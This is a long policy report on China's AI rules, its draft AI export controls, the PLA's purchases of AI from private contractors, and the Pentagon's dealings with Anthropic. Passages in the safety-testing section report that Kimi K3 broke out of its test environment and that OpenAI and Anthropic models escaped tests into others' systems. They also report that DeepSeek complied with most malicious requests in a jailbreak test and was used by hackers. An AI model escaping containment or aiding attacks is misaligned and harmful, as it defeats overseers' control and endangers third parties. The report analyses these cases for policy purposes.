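The 2023 measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a frontier model and run it internally for months without an assessment under the measures. This leaves much the same gap for accidents during testing as the EU's AI Act does. China is stricter after an accident. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure, though this duty falls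 mainly on whoever runs the affected network.

Officials enforce the rules on public services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. The Financial Times reported that year that CAC staff were questioning models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others to check their answers. In a spring 2025 campaign, regulators acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that had skipped registration. There is much less public evidence about how closely anyone checks risks that have no required passing score.

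### Labels and artificial companions

Since September 2025, companies have had to label text, images, audio and video made with AI, using both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms look for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find it or suspect that a file should have one. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The system should catch careless users of commercial apps, but it will do less about a fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home and removes the labelling code.

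In July 2026 China brought in rules on human-like services, meaning AI companions and other systems that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. The December 2025 draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would have made providers remind users that they were talking to a machine and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. A child would have needed a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion. If a user threatened suicide, a person would have had to take over the conversation. The draft also called for a security assessment once a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

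These duties protect users at least as much as they protect the party, which makes it hard to describe all Chinese AI regulation as censorship. Western child-safety campaigners have asked for much the same rules.

### What the state can demand from a company

Two general laws let the security services ask an AI company for help. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to hand over data that police or state security officers need for national security or a criminal investigation, once the officers have completed an approval procedure. It also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or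 police without permission.

A company that refuses to hand over data under the 2021 law faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, which would matter little to a company as large as Alibaba. The company's managers can also face fines, and a company has further reason to cooperate if it needs the CAC's approval for its next product.

Nobody outside the system knows how often the security services use these powers on AI companies. Because of the secrecy rule, the lack of public cases is weak evidence either way. Western officials sometimes go beyond the evidence by speaking as if every Chinese company were already passing on its customers' data. It is safer to say that a Chinese company could not promise a foreign customer that it would refuse a serious demand, because it has no independent court in which to fight one.

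The party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more party members work, and company law requires the employer to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company the party committee considers major decisions before the board does, but in a private one it has no such legal role. There, the committee organises party members and encourages the company to follow party policy, and much of its influence depends on whether the founder or senior managers belong to it.

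Small shareholdings give the state a more specific form of control. In 2021 an investor linked to the CAC bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its directors. In 2023 a similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. People call these stakes "golden shares" because they carry rights out of proportion to their size, such as a board seat or a say over content. Both subsidiaries publish news or video, so the stakes are better evidence of state control over media than over frontier research.

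### The crackdown and the law that followed

In November 2020 regulators halted a public share sale by Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, two days before the shares were due to start trading. Ant had expected to raise more than $34 billion. Ma had criticised financial regulators in a speech the previous month. Over the next two years the authorities fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power and the ride-hailing app Didi 8 billion yuan for mishandling data. They also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within months.

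Some of these actions had ordinary justifications. Alibaba, for example, had forced merchants to sell only on its platform, which competition authorities elsewhere also punish. But investors were frightened by how fast the decisions came and how little the companies could do to contest them.

Beijing has since tried to reassure private firms. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The Private Economy Promotion Law took effect that May. It promises private companies equal access to markets, forbids officials from inventing fees and fines, and tries to stop local police from seizing the assets of companies in other provinces to raise money. It also puts the promotion of the private economy under the party's leadership. A company could plausibly use the law to challenge a county government over invented fees, but not to challenge a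 decision by the central leadership.

In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts how the Commerce Ministry examined the deal, after which a security review led by the state planning agency reversed it. The case shows that the central government will still intervene in the sale of a private AI firm, even one that has moved abroad. It now wants a more regular way of controlling such transfers.

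### Draft limits on exporting AI

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the July 2025 edition, which added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. Beijing had added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, when Trump was trying to make ByteDance sell TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

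On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted, 23 of them in AI. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) invited comments until 15 November on the new bans and licences, which were still a draft on 17 November. But it also required certain exports to be registered, with immediate effect.

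The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require licences for 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The bans cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as defence and critical infrastructure. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence rather than be banned, presumably because defenders use it too. Some designs for AI processors and memory chips would also need a licence, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

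For large models, the draft would control the weights, source code, architecture and training methods of any model that meets one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a public evaluation

The compute threshold is the same as in Biden's order. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached it, and ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs used about a fifth as much compute. For now, the parameter test is the one that matters, and four Chinese models meet it, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

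The Alibaba model shows why the two tests give such different results. Its name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so Alibaba would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, nearly 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for the model underneath R1. Beijing's threshold is better suited to the large, compute-saving models that chip controls have encouraged, though a developer could still avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

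The ranking test is much vaguer. It can take account of overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or how often people worldwide use the model, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. A cheap, popular model that is far from the frontier might therefore need a licence. Officials would have a lot of discretion, which would make it harder for companies to plan releases.

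The draft's export rules also depend on a model's training data. The Data Security Law sorts sensitive information into "important data", whose leak could endanger national security or the economy, and "core data", which is more sensitive still. Under the draft, a company could not export a model trained on core data, and would need a licence to export one trained on important data, even if none of the data left the country with it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if the developer takes precautions and the model can't reproduce the important data.

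Important data and size are probably separate tests, since the law firm, ChinaTalk and the Associated Press account that KSL carried all treat them that way. The Straits Times treats them as parts of a single test, which would let a huge model trained only on public web pages leave China freely.

### One model, several ways abroad

Whether a company needs permission would also depend on how it reaches its foreign users. The table gives the ministry's answers for a model on the restricted list, from ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

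| What the developer does | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, a website or an API (a link between their software and the developer's servers) | Nothing |
| Puts a light version on users' own devices | Nothing |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | A licence, normally automatic |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | A licence, which can be automatic |
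| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | An ordinary licence |

The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-weight releases or academic papers. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

Under China's existing technology export regulations, a company applies for an ordinary licence in two steps. It first applies for a letter of intent, and it may not negotiate seriously with a buyer until it has one. Officials have 30 working days to decide on that application. After signing a contract, the company applies for the licence itself. A start-up trying to install its model for a bank in Jakarta could easily lose the deal to a competitor that can start at once.

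The ministry gives safety as its first reason for the export controls. Its spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, warned that malicious groups could use such technology to attack infrastructure and said that AI must remain under human control. The ban on exporting malware generators fits that explanation, but the controls on chip designs and training methods look more like protection for Chinese industry. ChinaTalk suggests that Xi doesn't separate the two aims, since he has described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security.

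The exemption for apps and APIs also limits how much the draft can improve safety. A criminal abroad could still use a restricted model through the developer's website, where the developer's own safeguards would be the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about a tougher measure, limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The draft lets these companies keep selling abroad while giving the state a say over who receives the technology.

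### The duty that already applies

A company must now register before it exports any of the 40 technologies, even if the export began before 16 October. This covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, and coming under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The company names the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. Because each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, some will probably register more than they need to out of caution, and others will recklessly register too little.

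Under the change-of-control trigger, a deal like the sale of Manus would now have to go through the register, and could also need a licence once the final catalogue is in force. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim register, and thinks Beijing is collecting data to help decide what to control.

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within six days and went ahead with an open-weight release and foreign licensing, according to an account run by the state broadcaster and quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. If this is true, the register is working and has caused little delay. But state media had an obvious reason to publicise two easy cases. No comparable report has appeared of a company that registered and had trouble, or of a penalty for failing to register.

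### Models released with weaker cyber skills

Chinese developers have started to limit what their models can do in cyberattacks. In November 2026 the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest Qwen flagship without the weights, so outsiders can't download the full version and retrain it for hacking.

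They connect these decisions to the October draft, and the timing is consistent with that. A model that can't write good malware is less likely to fall under the ban on exporting malware generators. But the draft was only a few weeks old, and some of the caution came before it. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. The July talks with officials may have mattered more than the text of the draft, and the companies could also see what Mythos and OpenAI's agents had done. Alibaba also had a commercial motive, because customers must pay for a model they can't download.

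It is also unclear how much weaker the models are. One way to weaken a model is to leave material about cyberattacks out of its training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called this a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but said that no method removes the risk entirely. Someone with the weights can later train the model on such material, using much less compute than it took to build the model. Keeping the weights private is a stronger protection, but it gives up the openness that won Chinese models many users.

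### Is Xi the only guardrail?

Trump's claim is wrong about companies. A Chinese developer that launched an unregistered chatbot, omitted the required labels or sold itself to Meta without permission could expect the state to intervene, as it has in cases much like these. China requires more of a chatbot before its public launch than the California and New York laws do.

The leaders of the Chinese Communist Party can do almost anything they like, unlike the country's companies. The laws on intelligence and data set out procedures that officials are supposed to follow, but no court can overrule the party's leaders, and the companies that crossed them in 2020 had nowhere to appeal.

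China's rules also lack the safeguards that American safety advocates would most want. None of the measures above requires developers to check, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape from its test environment. Nor do any require an outside audit like those the FRONTIER Act would introduce. For now, developers are mostly left to handle catastrophic risks themselves. This may change, as an official at the state planning agency said in early November that China was speeding up new safety standards and meant to build security into the development process.

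### Safety tests in Chinese laboratories

The developers have published little evidence of what they do about such risks. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and took the count from other research. Every company with a public chatbot has given the CAC an assessment, and some may test for weapons risks without saying so. But outsiders can't check private tests, and the CAC's pass marks give companies no reason to run them on pathogens.

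DeepSeek complied with 94% of malicious requests in the American jailbreak test, while the Chinese rule requires a model to refuse 95% of forbidden questions. The two figures measure different things, because the Chinese test consists largely of questions about politics and other prohibited content, while the American test used malicious requests and a technique to bypass safeguards. The Americans also ran the model themselves, without the filters that a company can add to its own website. Still, the contrast suggests that Chinese developers can teach a model to refuse when a regulator makes them, and that the regulator has mostly required refusals on other subjects.

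Newer results are similar. In April 2026 an independent assessment, which Anthropic also cites, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did. The UK AI Security Institute later tested Kimi K3, which broke out of its test environment. Ding and Anderson report that K3 did not then attack other companies' websites, but the researchers concluded that it lacked cybersecurity controls. The institute's finding is better evidence than Anthropic's figures because the institute has no commercial interest in the result. But it doesn't show that Chinese models are more likely to escape than American ones, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped from tests and got into other people's systems.

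In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model, which has weak safeguards, against organisations in 14 countries. Because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably would have helped only until someone undid that training.

The government is preparing a more demanding test. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts in July to build a safety benchmark. It will cover content, values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and will include jailbreak attacks, which would address the weakness that the Americans found in DeepSeek's model. But it will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the 2024 standards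 document. If the list is the same, a model could score well without being tested on whether it can help to grow a pathogen or escape its test environment. The British institute could learn more about the risk of escape by repeating its Kimi K3 test on K3.1 Pro, a version that Moonshot discusses less in terms of attack and more in terms of defence.

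## How the Chinese military obtains AI from private firms

China's chatbot rules cover services that companies offer to the public, so they hardly apply to the AI that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys. The PLA has separate rules, which mostly concern who may sell to it and who may handle secrets. Much of its AI comes from small contractors that are little known outside China. These contractors often build on a model that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, and the company that trained the model may have no part in the sale.

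### From a published request to delivery

In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province published a notice seeking a cyber range, a closed network on which soldiers practise attacking and defending computers. According to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, the unit wanted the range to work with DeepSeek and similar models and to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Such a purchase takes several steps, and a private firm can withdraw at most of them.

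PLA units post requests on a procurement website to give early warning of a purchase, ask for price quotations or invite open bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) found that most of the AI requests had small budgets and that many required delivery within three to six months. These deadlines suit small companies that can adapt existing software quickly.

A company must then show that it is eligible to bid. Many requests call for at least three years in business, which excludes the newest start-ups. Classified work also requires secrecy clearance, for which inspectors examine the company's premises, staff and ownership. Foreign investment can disqualify the company. It has to pay for secure rooms and trained staff before it knows whether it will win a contract, which is easier for a state-owned arms maker than for a firm of 50 people.

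Once the unit has chosen a supplier, it publishes an award notice with the winner's name and usually the price. Most notices also name up to three of the bidders. If the unit considered only one supplier, it announces a sole-source purchase instead. The public record normally ends there, because the PLA doesn't announce whether a system arrived, passed its tests or was ever used.

Thousands of organisations bid for these contracts, although most of the contracts are worth little. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) explains that a firm that fulfils one can get further work by invitation, often at better margins than on civilian work. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies and gain prestige. Newcomers don't get these invitations, so they have to start with the small public contracts.

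Major weapons are the hardest market to enter. The PLA has usually ordered them directly from state-owned companies, without competition.

### Military-civil fusion in policy and practice

Military-civil fusion is the policy of moving technology both ways between civilian and military users. It grew out of a narrower policy from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, both to help the economy and to make the firms more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. Xi has tried to open more military contracts to private firms, partly to give the state-owned ones some competition.

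Officials now use the phrase less often in public. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 leaves it out, according to Asia Times, but still calls for stronger "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", which is much the same goal. Beijing may have dropped the phrase because it irritated Washington.

The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is an example of this policy. A former fighter jet designer at a state-owned aircraft company founded it in 2016, and two regional governments soon invested large sums. Tengden sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership selling the PLA a complete weapon system, but that description overstates Tengden's separation from the state, given its founder's background and the regional governments' investments.

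American officials tend to stress theft and coercion. According to Asia Times, a State Department report of August 2025 describes how China forces foreign companies to hand over technology as a condition of entering its market, then passes it to the PLA. Chinese companies also have legal duties to assist the state. The PLA's AI contracts, however, look more like ordinary business. In 2023 and 2024, 3,789 organisations bid for AI work that the PLA had advertised, and many of them promote products for both civilian and military customers on their websites.

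It is also unclear how much difference the policy made. Of the private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues studied closely, 73 were founded from 2015 to 2017, when Xi was opening up military procurement. But those were also boom years for Chinese technology start-ups, and some of these firms would probably have existed without the policy.

### Who wins the contracts

The best public data on the PLA's AI suppliers comes from a study by McFaul and colleagues, published in September 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The team collected 2,857 contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. They identified those concerning AI by keyword search and, separately, with an OpenAI model, and a person settled the cases where the two methods disagreed. Their broad definition of AI includes drones, virtual reality and data collection, so some of the contracts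 involve little that most people would call AI.

In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, counting subsidiaries together with their parent companies. They call a company that reports no state ownership a "nontraditional vendor".

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
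|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the average value of the state-owned companies' contracts and the share of those contracts with no published price.

Nontraditional vendors made up almost three quarters of the organisations, but they won nearly half of the contracts and about a quarter of the disclosed money. Established defence suppliers remained the largest. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with close military ties. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, and the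 seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence won 114 between them.

Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20 contracts. Its work included speech translation and a decision-support system. It belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when a group that included iFlytek executives took it over. iFlytek itself has been under American export restrictions since 2019 for its role in surveillance in Xinjiang. Most other nontraditional vendors are younger and smaller. Two thirds were founded after 2010, and nontraditional vendors account for 208 of the 214 companies whose owners had committed less than $10 million in capital.

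McFaul and colleagues found that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, almost the same as the state-owned companies' 63%. They suggest that this challenges the belief that state-owned companies face little competition. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison covers only organisations that won at least twice, and the notices list no more than three bidders. The comparison therefore excludes start-ups that bid repeatedly without winning and those that lacked the clearance to bid.

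Civilian universities also supply AI to the PLA. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 AI contracts and Tsinghua University won seven. East China Normal University won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. An Australian database of military links had rated the university "low risk", so a foreign laboratory that checked the database before starting a joint project would have found little cause for concern.

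The PLA increased its AI purchases between 2023 and 2024. It published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%, and the disclosed value of the awards rose by 12.5%.

### What the PLA asks for

Requests show what the PLA wants better than awards do. Probasco and colleagues, also at CSET, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and focused on those for command, surveillance, targeting and cyber operations. They found none for a major weapons system. Many of the requests looked like experiments, in which the PLA pays a modest sum to test whether an idea works.

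Several units wanted software that would read news and social media, follow world events and predict how they would develop. Others wanted to combine readings from satellites, sonar and drones to find ships and submarines, which would interest a navy worried about American submarines near Taiwan. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of faces, voices and video clips in at least ten languages for making convincing fakes.

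Probasco and colleagues were surprised by how openly the PLA described such sensitive projects. They think it did so to reach companies that had never worked with the military and wouldn't otherwise know what it needed. They also link the PLA's interest in decision software to its doubts about its own officers' judgement. An officer whose superiors doubt his judgement may be reluctant to overrule the software.

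The PLA also asks for American chips. In May 2025, one of its laboratories requested sixteen of Nvidia's restricted H100s. A July 2024 request was for time on a supercomputer with Nvidia A100s or V100s. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of such requests since 2023. Jensen Huang, as Nvidia's chief executive, argued that security concerns would keep the PLA from relying on American chips. The requests show that some units want them anyway, though other requests require Chinese hardware. How many units got the American chips is unclear from the requests.

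### A contractor doesn't need the developer's consent

When a PLA unit asks for a DeepSeek system, it usually wants a contractor to install DeepSeek's model on military computers and connect it to the unit's own data. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose, so the contractor can download the model, adapt it and sell the result without paying or telling DeepSeek.

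This also makes the three-year rule less of an obstacle than it seems, because the rule applies to the company that bids. An older contractor could meet it and install a model from a developer too young to bid. Probasco and colleagues cite requests for models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023, as evidence that the PLA doesn't always apply the rule, but an older contractor could have filled those requests without breaking it.

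The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to use them with models it called DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek-70B is probably the version of R1 that DeepSeek made by retraining Meta's Llama. If so, a Chinese weapons laboratory planned to use a model that Meta had trained and DeepSeek had improved, and neither company could stop it. Meta's terms forbid such use, but Meta has little chance of enforcing them against the PLA in court.

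The PLA seems to favour DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to its report in Taipei Times (2025). DeepSeek and the Chinese defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions. The PLA has also sought other models. In October 2024 it wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network, and in January 2026 it wanted servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. Recorded Future (2025), a company that sells security research, judged from patents and other documents that the PLA very likely uses Chinese and foreign models in its intelligence work.

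None of this shows that the developers are helping the military. The evidence of contact is better for Zhipu. A November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China has an annex on the company and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), people associated with a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the company and the military, but did not say what the visitors discussed. They could have been negotiating a contract, asking for technical advice or warning Zhipu about a leak.

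Some military researchers build their own AI models instead of buying from Chinese companies. In a review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, Reuters found that researchers with military links had distilled American models into small ones of their own. In one paper, members of a PLA cyber and intelligence unit described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then training a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could handle secret code inside military networks.

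McFaul and Bresnick conclude that American chip controls also slow the PLA, because China's best models come from private laboratories and the PLA uses those models. They are right about future models, but the controls do not affect the models already on military servers, which may be good enough to translate documents or sort satellite images. The PLA's own slow adoption could also hold it back for years, in which case a six-month delay to the next DeepSeek model would hardly matter.

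### The rise and suspension of Shanxi 100 Trust

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, examined the PLA's notices for DeepSeek-based tools and found that private companies had won most of the contracts. It suggests that state-owned companies were slower to adapt to new technology. This is consistent with the CSET finding that state-owned companies are the largest suppliers. Connecting a published model to a unit's files is a small, quick job, whereas CSET's figures also include drones and large command systems, and come from the two years before DeepSeek became popular.

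Jamestown's sample is fairly small, with dozens of documents from a six-month period on a website that carries about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters couldn't verify all of the tenders.

One of the biggest winners was Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a company with 266 employees. Unlike most small firms, it was eligible for classified work, and it was the only wholly private company in a national scheme to replace foreign computer technology. It sells computers and servers built mainly on Huawei's processors. Jamestown describes its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan in total, as all for AI hardware, so 100 Trust supplied machines to run models such as DeepSeek's rather than a competing model. Its customers included the PLA and the state-owned missile and rocket maker China Aerospace Science and Technology.

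On 8 February 2026 the purchasing office of the PLA's Cyberspace Force announced that 100 Trust had submitted falsified documents in a bid. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (QOSHE, 2026), by the policy analyst Charles Sun, reports that the company may not sell to any branch of the armed forces for one year, and that the ban also covers its legal representative and the agent who handled the bid. According to Sun, the company had claimed that Xi himself reviewed its products three times.

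Sun says that falsified bids are common in PLA procurement. He blames the speed of the market, in which the PLA wants more AI than reliable companies can supply, so bidders exaggerate what they can do. He adds that Beijing has removed more than 100 senior officers, many over corruption in procurement, which leaves fewer experienced people to check the claims. Alternatively, the purge may have made the remaining officials strict enough to catch a practice their predecessors ignored. It is hard to choose between these explanations without knowing what 100 Trust falsified. A forged certificate of past sales would be a much smaller problem than a faked test result.

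The case shows that clearance and political favour are poor evidence that a product works. It also counts against the idea that the party's control over private companies lets the PLA take their best technology at will. Like any customer, the PLA depends on what companies tell it about their products, and some companies lie.

Sun thinks American chip controls helped companies like 100 Trust, because firms that can't buy Nvidia's chips turn to Huawei's and then seek military contracts to prove their loyalty. The switch to Huawei is well supported, but the loyalty motive is a guess, and a company might want military contracts simply because they pay well.

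### What the notices can't show

All of this evidence comes from purchases that the PLA chose to make public. It excludes secret contracts, which probably cover the most advanced systems, so it may misrepresent who supplies the PLA as well as how much it buys. If the PLA advertises partly to attract newcomers, they will win a larger share of advertised contracts than of all contracts. Nontraditional vendors' share of secret contracts could be far lower than three quarters, and outsiders have no good way to estimate it.

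The 2,090 award notices that list a price total $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces, so the known AI contracts account for roughly a thousandth of military spending. Either the PLA spends very little on AI or, more plausibly, most of the spending is secret or hidden inside larger weapons programmes.

The notices also don't show how good the systems are, and Chinese researchers disagree about that. A team at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which it estimated would take human planners 48 hours. The claim doesn't cover how many of the assessments were right. Experts at a PLA artillery academy, cited by Jamestown, warned that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave unstable or overaggressive advice about targets. They also called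 V3 more compact than R1, although the full versions are the same size. Other PLA writers worry about leaks, tampering and decisions that nobody can explain afterwards.

The House committees didn't identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, though Jamestown says some pilot projects have begun. Probasco and colleagues can't tell which requests led to working systems. They also warn that the requests they quote are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them. Beijing has already restricted foreign access to company registers and court records. If it does the same with procurement notices, foreign researchers will lose even this partial evidence.

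### The American list of Chinese military companies

The Pentagon keeps a public list of companies that it believes work with the Chinese military. People call it the 1260H list, after the section of a 2021 defence law that requires it. Asia Times reports that the June 2026 version names 188 companies. The Pentagon added Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and restored two makers of memory chips, YMTC and CXMT. It had released a similar list in February but withdrew it over concerns about diplomatic timing.

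A company on the list can't win Pentagon contracts or research funding. It can still trade with other Americans, although investors may fear that stricter measures will follow. Alibaba denies the Pentagon's claim and says it operates independently of the Chinese military. The Chinese embassy called the policy discriminatory.

The case against Alibaba rests partly on secret intelligence. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that a White House memo alleged the company gave the PLA access to customer data, and that employees had passed on software flaws that the makers hadn't yet fixed. Alibaba called this a malicious attempt to damage trade relations. If true, the claims are far more serious than the use of Qwen in a military office, because someone at the company would have had to decide to hand over the customer data or secret flaws. The public case against BYD goes back to a 2019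 report by the research firm Radarlock, which said that BYD had shared technology with state-owned arms makers and won an award for battery work with a defence institute.

The Pentagon's list is not well suited to smaller contractors. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors were not under American sanctions. Adding hundreds of them would require a lot of investigation and might achieve little, since many have no American business to lose. Sun points out that the owner of a small company can also close it and register a new one with the same staff. Alibaba has shareholders in New York and customers around the world, so it can't do the same, and the Pentagon's decision harms it.

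That cost could give large developers a reason to refuse military work, but only if refusing kept them off the list. A developer can decline a contract or turn away visitors from a cyber unit, but it can't recall weights that the PLA has already downloaded. If Washington treats a PLA request for DeepSeek or Qwen as proof that the developer is helping, a company gains nothing by refusing military work. The Pentagon would do better to base its listing decisions on sales, technical support and shared data, which a company can choose to stop, although they are harder to find in public notices.

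## What American firms can refuse their military, and how the two systems compare

An American AI company can turn down military work and publicly explain why. Anthropic did so in February 2026, and the government responded by labelling it a national security risk. The dispute is the best recent test of how much freedom American developers have to refuse, and of whether that freedom puts the United States at a disadvantage against China.

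### How the Pentagon gets a commercial model

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of how the Pentagon obtained Anthropic's model, Claude.

A developer needs clearance before it can support classified projects. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified cloud work. The next month the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI too. These were "other transaction" agreements, which let the Pentagon skip most of its ordinary purchasing rules when testing a prototype. Anthropic's ceiling alone was about twice the published value of the AI contracts that 243 private suppliers won from the PLA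 in 2023 and 2024, though secret Chinese contracts may be much larger.

Anthropic hands each model to the Pentagon or to a contractor that builds it into a larger system. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test the model on realistic prompts before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests. Once the model is installed, the company can't change it, switch it off or see what users ask it.

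A usage policy in the contract sets out what the customer may not do. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than the public. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

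### What the government can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. It lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. Biden's 2023 executive order on safety tests used a separate power in the Act to gather information.

Nobody knows whether the government's power to issue priority orders would work for a language model. Presidents have used it for goods that companies already sell. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and a developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government would have an even weaker case for ordering a developer to retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks, because the developer would have to make something it doesn't sell. No court has ruled on either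 point.

Trump also issued a national security memorandum on AI in June 2026. A president can use such a memorandum to tell agencies how to buy and use AI, as Biden did in 2024, but needs a law such as the Defense Production Act to make an unwilling company sell.

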